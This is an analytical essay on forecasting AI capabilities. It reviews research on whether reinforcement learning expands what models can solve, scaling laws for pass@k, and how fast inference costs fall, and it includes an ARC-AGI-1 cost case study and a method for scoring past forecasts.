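*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives much stronger evidence that training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The researchers wrote a family of programming puzzles in an invented language, and a four-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed, as expected when a model almost never succeeds. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This also stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions, but the model had improved enough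 to succeed occasionally. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

A forecaster who counted only complete solutions would have predicted none after training. The partial scores were a clue that training might work, because they must have differed between attempts or they couldn't have guided it. Models trained on other puzzles in the same collection coped with harder versions and new combinations, but did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of strategy.

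Training may benefit agents that use tools in a different way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a search tool and tested it on questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and failed on one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a benefit. On mathematics problems without the tool, both models solved 84 of 100.

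*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on four interactive benchmarks, and it persisted as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank when each attempt was limited to a few turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. This seems to be partly because the training mostly taught the agent to recover from mistakes. On two of the benchmarks, the trained model chose the better next action in only 43% and 47% of ordinary situations, but in about two thirds of situations that followed an error. A successor improved this way might do much better than its predecessor on long runs but no better on short ones, which would make it a poor fit for a forecast about ordinary budgets.

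Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do:

- If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent.
- If it has every component skill but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that some complete solutions turn up during training.
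- If it lacks a component skill, it probably needs new training data first.

In Qu's experiments on three small models, some models that performed every component reliably still failed to improve, because they never happened on a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the components fixed this. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its model learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if earlier training had included chains of two.

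The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning only sharpened a model that had first been trained on worked solutions, but it improved both pass@1 and pass@32 in a model that had skipped that step. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would eventually overtake the trained one, since some of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed hundreds.

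### A ceiling or a floor

If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the old model's score at a very large number of attempts is a ceiling for the successor at every budget. The successor's pass@1 would fall between the old model's pass@1 and that ceiling. The successor would still fail a task that the old model never solved in thousands of attempts, and if the old model's score stopped rising with more attempts, the successor's score could not rise past that level.

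If training extends the range of tasks a model can solve, today's model's score with a lot of thinking is closer to a minimum for its successor. The successor should solve most of the tasks that today's model solves only with a lot of thinking, plus others that nobody has seen today's model solve. Repeated failure by today's model would then give little reassurance that its successor will also fail.

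Sun and colleagues' puzzles are exceptions to the ceiling, and the 175 questions that ProRL lost are exceptions to the floor. The ceiling still looks like a good approximation for another round of reinforcement learning on the same base model. In Wu and colleagues' six comparisons, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes.

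The models in this dispute are small, and academic training runs are short by the standards of large developers. A new release from a leading developer, by contrast, usually involves more than one round of reinforcement learning, and AISI found that recent releases improved mainly in reach and reliability. A closer test would check whether later releases reliably solve the FrontierMath problems that earlier ones solved at least once. Until there is clearer evidence, it seems safer to treat the old curve as a rough floor for a whole release, while expecting some individual tasks to fall below it.

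### What the mechanism leaves out

A successor may start from a new base model, with more parameters and different training text, so its rare successes could differ from its predecessor's. Duan found that the problems that improved most on one base model were mostly not those that improved most on the other, with a correlation of only 0.25. A new base model could therefore change which tasks become reliable, even if the total score rises as expected.

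New data can add facts that more thinking would never supply, but reinforcement learning doesn't seem to do this. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), trained models recalled facts much more easily than untrained ones in up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The training had mostly made facts already stored in the model easier to retrieve. Distillation from a stronger model can add more. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model across the whole pass@k curve, but a developer who distils a model's own long runs has no stronger teacher.

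Tools can also let a model solve tasks that the old curve doesn't capture. Zhai and colleagues use the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. An agent limited to one search can't look up the director and then the nationality, however many times it tries. If today's evaluation leaves out a tool that the successor will have, or allows too few uses of it, a flat curve is weak evidence of how the successor will perform.

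The argument is weakest for tasks without a reliable verifier. On problems that a model rarely solves, even a verifier that seldom makes mistakes can accept more wrong answers than right ones, as the earlier example showed. Training would then mostly reward wrong answers and could make correct ones even less frequent.

Developers do train on such tasks, using a language model as the judge. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), this kind of training raised the average quality score of AI-written weather reports by 10% to 26%, and all three language models that graded the reports agreed that they had improved. But a weather report can earn partial marks, so almost every attempt provides a useful training signal. The result doesn't show that a judge can pick out the one good answer in a thousand, as it would need to for training to make a rare success reliable.

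## Predicting a planned model from smaller ones

A developer can forecast a successor more directly by first training several small models with the method planned for the large one. It measures how their scores rise with training, then fits a formula to predict the large model's score before building it. The developer doesn't need to know how much training would raise scores as much as a given amount of extra thinking. But this approach takes many training runs, so outsiders mostly have to work with models that others have released.

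### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It concerns HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI used smaller models, each with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is training compute and a problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that solve it. The company registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information it had before training began.

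A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI needed problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4 came very close to the prediction on the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted. According to OpenAI, its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report gives no figure for the error.

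The average logarithm also differs from the usual score. A model that always solves one problem and solves another 1% of the time has a usual score of 50.5%. A model that solves both problems 10% of the time has the same average logarithm but scores only 10%. Sorting problems by difficulty reduces this discrepancy, but leaving out the hardest ones removes the cases where a successor's new abilities would be most informative.

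### Success rates too small for an ordinary test

OpenAI didn't publish its method in full. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open version called PassUntil. A small model may score zero on a hard test even though its chance of success is slowly rising. PassUntil therefore samples answers to each problem until one or two pass or it reaches a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. It estimates the success rate as passes divided by attempts.

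The law they fitted is

success rate = exp(−c × N⁻ᵃ),

where N is the number of parameters. It follows from a simple argument. To give a correct answer, the model has to produce each of its tokens, and the probabilities multiply. The negative logarithms of those probabilities therefore add up, and each one tends to shrink as a power of model size. The argument assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than the others and that all its tokens become easier at the same rate.

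Suppose each tenfold increase in model size cuts the negative logarithm by 40%:

| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(success rate) | 11.5 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Success rate | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 8% | 22% | 41% |

The two smallest models would probably score zero on a test with 100 problems and one attempt at each. With enough attempts, an evaluator can measure both rates and extend the line. But the forecast is sensitive to errors. If the smallest model's rate were 0.002% instead of 0.001%, the line through the first two points would give 32% for the largest model instead of 41%.

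Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of data and used those with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how one with 2.4 billion would perform. They fitted the law first to each test's average success rate, then to each problem separately. For problems too hard to produce enough successes, they instead used the probability the model assigned to a reference answer.

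| Task and series | Actual rate | Forecast from average | Forecast from separate problems | Relative error of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

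The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the lowest of the four. The test was also much easier than OpenAI's. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the target had only about 2.6 times the training compute of the largest model used in the forecast, compared with at least 1,000 times for GPT-4.

Stopping after one or two successes also makes small rates look too high on average, because a lucky early success raises the estimate a lot. If the true rate is 0.1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.7%, and stopping at the second gives about 0.2%. The large model's "actual" rate can have the same bias, so the forecast could match it closely even if both are too high.

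Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt, and five of them did not follow the law. On those five, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the law as the models grew, so a forecast based on small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few measurements to tell whether they followed it. The researchers suggest that a model may have several internal ways of doing a task and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows, but they tested this explanation only loosely.

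### Sloth: estimating skills from public benchmarks

Outsiders can avoid the cost of training models by pooling results from existing ones made by many developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within a family, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

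Ruan and colleagues used these factors to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also used small models to predict how much voting over several answers would help larger ones. But their method needs the target model's ordinary benchmark scores, so it only works for models that already exist.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, removed that requirement. Their method estimates each skill from the number of parameters, s, and the number of training tokens, t:

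skill = a + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s × log t).

The three b values are the same for every family, but a differs and covers everything else about how a developer trains its models, such as the quality of the data. One small model from a family is enough to estimate that family's a.

To predict repeated sampling, they used the recorded attempts on MATH, a set of competition problems, from *Large Language Monkeys*. The method has three steps:

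1. Fit the skill formula to 12 benchmarks, leaving out the largest model in each of three families: Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia.
2. For each MATH problem, use seven smaller models to learn how the chance of solving it depends on a model's skills.
3. Estimate the three missing models' skills and their chance of solving each problem, then calculate pass@k from those chances.

The output is a whole curve for each model, including a forecast for every problem. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the forecasts as accurate, but their main text shows the match only in a plot and gives no numerical error. The second step also has data from only seven models. If the formula uses three skills, as in their analysis of what the skills mean, it has four numbers to fit for each problem from those seven models. If almost none of them can solve a problem, the forecaster has very little evidence about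 when a larger model will solve it.

### A direct law for compute and attempts

Many forecasts first predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and then convert the loss into a benchmark score. Errors in the first step carry over to the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss. Their basic law for a model's score with one attempt is

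−log(score) = A ÷ Cᵃ.

For repeated attempts at programming problems, they extend it to

log(−log pass@k) = w + x log C + y log k + z (log C × log k).

The inputs are training compute, C, and the number of attempts, k. The last term allows extra attempts to help more as training compute increases, as they did on HumanEval. If this holds more widely, the exchange rate grows with the number of attempts, and a horizontal shift will not correctly predict the successor's curve.

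The Apple researchers ran 130 training experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters, using up to 350 billion tokens of data. To test the pass@k law, they fitted it to HumanEval results from models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and given at most 32 attempts. The average error was 1.1 percentage points on the data used for fitting and 2.8 points, or 7.9% of the actual score, on the remaining results. Those results included both models trained with more computation and larger numbers of attempts, so the overall error doesn't show which was harder to predict.

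The single-attempt law had a clearer test. Krajewski and colleagues used it to predict scores on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the training compute of those used for fitting. The error averaged 2.0 points but was 5.6 on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. When they compared the direct law with two versions of the two-step method, its average error was 1.5 points, while the other two averaged 4.4 and 4.7.

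These forecasts apply only to models trained on a similar mixture of data. When the researchers trained another set of models on general web text, results on mathematics and programming stayed close to chance, while other benchmarks still followed the law. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a minimum amount of training compute, which varied by task.

### Adding model size and training data

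A small model trained on a lot of data can use the same training compute as a large model trained on less. The small model uses less compute per attempt, so a user can run more attempts with the same inference compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* with two laws that take model size N, training tokens D and the number of attempts k as inputs.

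The first law predicts the average negative logarithm of pass@k across problems:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ + G ÷ kᶜ.

The second predicts pass@k itself from a beta distribution of success rates, as Kazdan and colleagues did, but makes the distribution depend on model size and training data.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 85 models and tested them on other models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. (The paper gives the number of test models as 21 in one place and 16 in another.) The relative error was 2.8% for the first law and 8.4% for the second, and both forecasts were too optimistic. The errors may not be directly comparable, because the first law predicts a loss and the second predicts a score. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the test models used no more training compute than the largest models in the fit, so the test shows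 how well the laws predict the effect of changing the balance between size and data, but not how well they predict a much bigger training run.

The first law did better in the test, but it can't be right for very large numbers of attempts. Its last term is the same for every model, so extra attempts multiply every model's score by the same factor (using the geometric mean across problems). If a large model scores twice as high as a small one with one attempt, the law implies that it also does so with a million, so the small model can never pass 50%. But repeated attempts eventually solve every problem that a model has any chance of solving. The Apple law avoids this mistake because it predicts that both models' scores approach 100%.

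### How much training compute predicts on its own

Roberts and colleagues also show that a forecast from training compute alone can miss differences between models. They gave different models the same training compute and the same compute per token for answering. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% and a 455-million-parameter model scored 27.3%. The answering compute was enough for about 27 attempts per question with the small model but only about two with the larger one. A formula that ignores model size and the number of attempts would predict the same score for both.

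Training compute is a better predictor when the number of attempts is fixed. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of predicting pass@k for the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters. The first used training compute alone, the second used model size and training tokens, and the third used the probability the model gave to reference solutions. The three methods were about equally accurate overall. Treating model size and training tokens separately fitted the existing models better but hardly improved the forecast for the largest one.

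The compute-only forecast on GSM8K was useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's training compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30. The constants in the reference-solution law settled much earlier, even when the fit used only models with up to 100,000 times less training compute than the target. That makes this law an interesting candidate for long-range forecasts, although its predictions weren't clearly better in this test.

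The compute law fitted to all the Pythia models implies a ceiling of about 14% on single-attempt GSM8K scores, however much compute the developer adds. OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4, though it had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training. With about a hundred attempts, the ceiling in the Pythia fit disappears. This offers some support for the idea that heavy sampling reveals more about future models than single attempts do, but the evidence comes from one model family and a fairly easy test.

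Performance on multiple-choice tests is also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models place on the wrong options. A forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers change.

### Whether the same compute keeps buying the same score

Developers also improve their methods, so a law fitted to last year's models may be out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied this with about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new evaluations of openly available models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98% of models fall below at a given amount of compute for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.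 The scores come from models that have also been through later stages, so the curve estimates the scores developers can reach with the methods of the time.

They then checked whether the curve from one period still held in the next. It did on four of six benchmarks:

- BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks
- GPQA, the set of hard science questions
- MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects
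- MUSR, which tests reasoning about stories

On these four, the share of newer models below the old curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH Lvl 5, which contains the hardest competition problems in MATH. IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was a lesser exception.

The main check covers a fairly short time. Each forecast extended only one period ahead, the test periods lasted three months each, and the last ended in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated 2,400 models released up to March 2026 that were not on the original leaderboard. The old curves mostly stayed above the best new scores, again with MATH Lvl 5 as the main exception. But a curve that excludes the top 2% of models can look stable even when a few developers have found a much better method, and those developers matter most to someone forecasting frontier models.

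Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the period covered by their data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro increase is compatible with a stable relationship between training compute and attainable score if later models of the same size trained on more data, and so used more compute.

### From small open models to frontier reasoning models

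The three pass@k methods cover parallel attempts with a verifier, but not serial scaling. None of them has a separate term for reinforcement learning or for the length of a model's reasoning. To forecast a serial curve, a developer would need to vary the amount of reinforcement learning and the thinking budget across its small models.

Later training is likely to matter most on the tasks where reasoning models have improved most. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval. The Apple laws use only pretrained models. Roberts and colleagues trained their models further on worked answers and found that small models with many attempts still did better, but they didn't test reinforcement learning.

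A formula that fits one model family well can also predict another poorly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used two standard formulas to predict models' benchmark scores from their true loss. Errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families, including one with a different architecture, as on new runs of familiar models. The researchers' neural network had an average error of 1.99 points across 66 tasks, against 3.56 for the more common formula. However, it needs data from the first 20% of the target's training run, so it can't predict the scores of a model that is only planned.

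A leading developer can probably manage the gap in scale between the small models and the planned one. If the limit is a factor of 100, as it was for Pythia with up to a hundred attempts, a developer planning a $1 billion training run would need a comparable small run costing about $10 million. Outsiders face a much larger gap. The largest experiments in the Apple study used about 4 × 10²² operations, and recent frontier models have probably used thousands of times more.

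The cost of sampling may be a bigger obstacle. A model with a 0.001% success rate on a problem succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. At one cent per attempt, which might be typical for a short programming problem, that many attempts cost $1,000. At $10 per attempt, roughly what a run cost in AISI's earlier hacking tests, they cost $1 million for a single problem. The method that worked on HumanEval is therefore hard to apply to long agent tasks, unless the evaluator can measure progress on smaller parts of each task.

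Small models may also succeed too rarely to learn from a pass-or-fail reward. A developer could train ten of them, see no benefit from reinforcement learning on a hard task, and wrongly conclude that the large model won't benefit either. Measuring each small model's success rate before reinforcement learning would help identify the tasks where this might happen.

The small-model results are good evidence that a developer can forecast the results of repeated sampling when it keeps the data and training method much the same, but weak evidence about the numbers to expect from a frontier reasoning model. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register more performance predictions before large training runs. Registering a forecast of a reasoning model's whole inference scaling curve, including results on the hardest problems, would test the method far better than another fit to small pretrained models.

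## Estimating when a capability becomes cheap

A forecast that later models will do cheaply what today's model does at great expense needs a date before anyone can plan around it. A forecaster can estimate one from what the result costs today, the cost at which it would count as ordinary, and the factor by which the cost of a fixed result falls each year:

years = log(cost today ÷ ordinary cost) ÷ log(yearly fall).

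A cost that drops from $10,000 to $10 has fallen by a factor of 1,000. If it falls tenfold a year, that takes log₁₀(1,000) ÷ log₁₀(10), or three years. The table shows the wait at other rates, and for Brown's example of a result whose cost falls from $1 million to $100.

| Yearly fall | $10,000 to $10 | $1 million to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 10× | 3 years | 4 years |
| 50× | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
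| 100× | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 1,000× | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 10,000× | 9 months | 1 year |

The rate at which costs fall is usually the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. A tenfold error in either cost moves the date by a year if costs fall tenfold a year, and by less if they fall faster. But published estimates of the yearly fall range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 900, so the wait for the $10,000 result could be anywhere from one year to 13.

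### How fast prices have fallen

The widest range comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. They took past record scores on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond. For each score, they kept every model that reached it at a lower price per token than any earlier model had, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the fall was 40-fold a year.

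The fastest trends also covered short periods. The 900-fold figure appears to be for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and it was fitted to four models released within seven months. Over that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, or about 60-fold. The yearly figure extrapolates that pace over another five months. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, said it was unclear whether such rapid falls would continue, but was fairly confident that a new capability quickly becomes much cheaper once a leading model has it.

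Epoch AI left reasoning models out of this analysis because they write many more tokens per answer, so a price per token would make them look too cheap. Leaving them out is a serious gap for a forecast about thinking. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) includes reasoning models by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark from each model's token counts and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The paper regresses the logarithm of this cost on the model's score and the date, so the date coefficient gives the fall in cost at a fixed score. Its main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

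The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on practice versions of the AIME mathematics exam (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software test, was 4.7-fold a year, but its interval of 0.7 to 32 is compatible with no fall.

Gundlach and colleagues say their estimates differ from Epoch AI's because they costed whole runs, covered a later period and included many more models per benchmark. In both analyses, the cost of high scores fell faster than the cost of low ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Forecasters should probably give the faster rates more weight when they estimate how soon a result at the edge of what models can do will become cheap.

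*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years among mid-range ones, a fall of only 1.9-fold or 1.6-fold a year. But these rates don't account for improvements in the models within each price tier. The cost of running whichever model holds the record has risen by 3- to 18-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, because new records took larger models and more thinking. Neither trend measures the cost of a fixed result, which the dating formula requires.

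### Hardware, algorithms and margins

Whether a rate will last depends on its causes. Gundlach and colleagues separate the effects of hardware, algorithms and competition. They take the hardware cost of a given amount of computation to fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. To isolate better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation, they look at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rival companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run, and its price mostly follows the technology. Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in open-weight prices by the hardware factor to get the part due to algorithms. They attribute the extra fall that appears when the sample includes closed models to competition squeezing profit margins.

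| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice exams |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Lower margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| All three multiplied | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The two algorithm estimates agree more closely than the data justify, since the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. But a figure near 3 has some independent support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that it is close to the rate at which algorithms have reduced the computation needed for pretraining.

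Margins may still have room to shrink, but they can't shrink forever because sellers have to cover their costs. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models are 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. If closed models came down to that level, their prices would fall tenfold, but only once. For a date several years away, it therefore seems safer to count only improvements in hardware and algorithms, which together cut costs about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the $10,000 result takes four and a half years to reach $10.

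### Why extravagant results may get cheap faster

None of these measured rates comes near the 10,000-fold yearly fall in Brown's illustration. Gundlach and colleagues do mention one drop at that pace, when $0.10 bought about the same score on the AIME exams as $1 had three months earlier. Four such drops in a row would make 10,000-fold in a year. But that pace didn't last, since the average over their whole period was about 12-fold a year.

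Brown's illustration does differ from most of the data in that it starts from a result bought with an extreme budget, and there is a reason to expect the cost of such results to fall faster. Suppose that each tenfold increase in budget adds b points to a model's score, and that models released a year later score g points higher at the same budget. If the curves are straight and parallel, the cost of a fixed score falls each year by a factor of

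10^(g/b).

If newer models gain 12 points a year and b is also 12, the cost of reaching a given score falls tenfold in a year. If b is 4, the same gain cuts the cost 1,000-fold. When b is small, the older model's last few points require a large increase in spending, and a slightly better model can reach the same score without it. This may be part of the reason high scores have become cheap so quickly.

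### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

The benchmark ARC-AGI-1 is an example where the initial budget was extreme. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's unreleased o3-preview model on 100 unpublished puzzles in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the larger budget went entirely on parallel attempts. The curve was shallow, with the score rising only about five points per tenfold increase in spending.

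| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% | – |
| Summer 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95% | $0.73 |

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did far worse than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on its low thinking setting and 53% on medium. On high, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products and not trained directly on the puzzles. It also said that the preview's thinking budget was not available in the released version.

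That summer, The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported that xAI's Grok 4 led with about 68%, at about $1 per puzzle. Both Grok 4 and GPT-5 were cheap, but neither matched even the December score that had cost $26 per puzzle. Someone who checked the forecast then could easily have concluded that it had failed.

GPT-5.2 Pro passed the preview's best score in December 2025. It cost $11.64 per puzzle, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted by Willison, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes this as a roughly 390-fold saving. GPT-5.5 reportedly reached 95% at $0.73 per puzzle in spring 2026. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

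ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. If that counts as the ordinary cost, the cost of the preview's best result had to fall about 900-fold to match it. That would take nearly five years at the fourfold yearly fall that Forethought assumed in January 2025, three years at a tenfold yearly fall, and about 21 months at Epoch AI's median of 50-fold. It actually took at most 16 months, so a forecast using any of the three rates would have been too late.

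Most of the saving came from using fewer tokens. The preview used 57 million tokens per puzzle in its larger setting. GPT-5.2 Pro's output tokens cost $168 per million, so $11.64 buys about 69,000 of them. Token use therefore fell roughly 800-fold in a year, while the price per token doubled from the $80 per million that ARC Prize assumed for the preview. The drop in cost shows no sign of cheaper hardware or lower margins, though the Pro price may cover extra computation that the token count leaves out.

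In the next step, from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5, the 16-fold drop in cost came mostly from a lower price per token, by contrast. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, which is lower than GPT-5.2 Pro's price by a factor of 5.6. The remaining factor of about 3 came from using fewer tokens.

### Reasons to discount the example

The starting cost is an estimate, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. ARC Prize first revised its figures using the price of o1-pro, an older model, then switched to the price of o3-pro. One row of its table still works out at about $600 per million tokens, which is 7.5 times the o3-pro price and looks like a remnant of the first revision. At $600 per million tokens, the 87.5% result would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle, and the cost would have fallen about 2,900-fold over the following year. If the starting cost was instead $3,000 per puzzle,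 the figure used by Forethought and by Gundlach et al., it would have fallen about 260-fold. The drop in token counts is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the price chosen.

Training on similar puzzles is harder to allow for. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the result. Later models may also have trained on many similar puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that developers are now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether they mean to or not. The private puzzles resemble the public ones, so training on the public set can help a model on the private test even if it has never seen that test. As evidence of overfitting, they cite a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code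 for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. They couldn't measure how much such training helps.

Developers also had unusually strong reasons to improve on this test. Four leading laboratories published ARC-AGI scores with their models in 2025, and outside companies built software specifically for the puzzles. One company, Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at 38 times the cost per puzzle. A single proof or piece of software that costs $1 million today is unlikely to attract that much targeted effort, so its cost may fall more slowly. People also retell the ARC-AGI-1 story because the fall in cost was so large, so it may not be typical.

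A low cost on one kind of puzzle also didn't carry over to the next. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with interactive environments, where the solver must discover the rules by exploring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it the same spring it nearly completed ARC-AGI-1. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that GPT-5.6 did about 20 times better three months later, in a run that cost close to $20,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on levels it completed. The cost of solving interactive puzzles may well fall as it did for the older ones, but to estimate when, a forecaster in the spring of 2026 would have needed a separate starting cost, which GPT-5.5's near-zero score didn't provide.

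## How past forecasts turned out

ARC-AGI-1 became cheap to solve sooner than any of the usual yearly rates implied, but people cite this example because they already know the outcome. To judge the method, we need forecasts that could have turned out wrong and a fair way to score them.

### Marking a forecast

Four questions settle most of what a correct forecast is worth:

- Did the forecaster publish it before anyone knew the result?
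- Did it name a thinking budget for the successor? A model that matches an old score on an equally large budget confirms nothing about cost.
- Did the benchmark stay the same in between?
- Did it do better than extending the past trend in scores, which takes no knowledge of thinking budgets?

The last comparison can be put as a number:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ trend's error).

Suppose the trend gives a forecast of 50%, the inference scaling curve gives 60%, and the successor scores 58%. The trend is off by eight points and the curve by two, so the skill is 0.75. A skill of zero means the curve's forecast was as accurate as the trend's, and a negative skill means it was less accurate.

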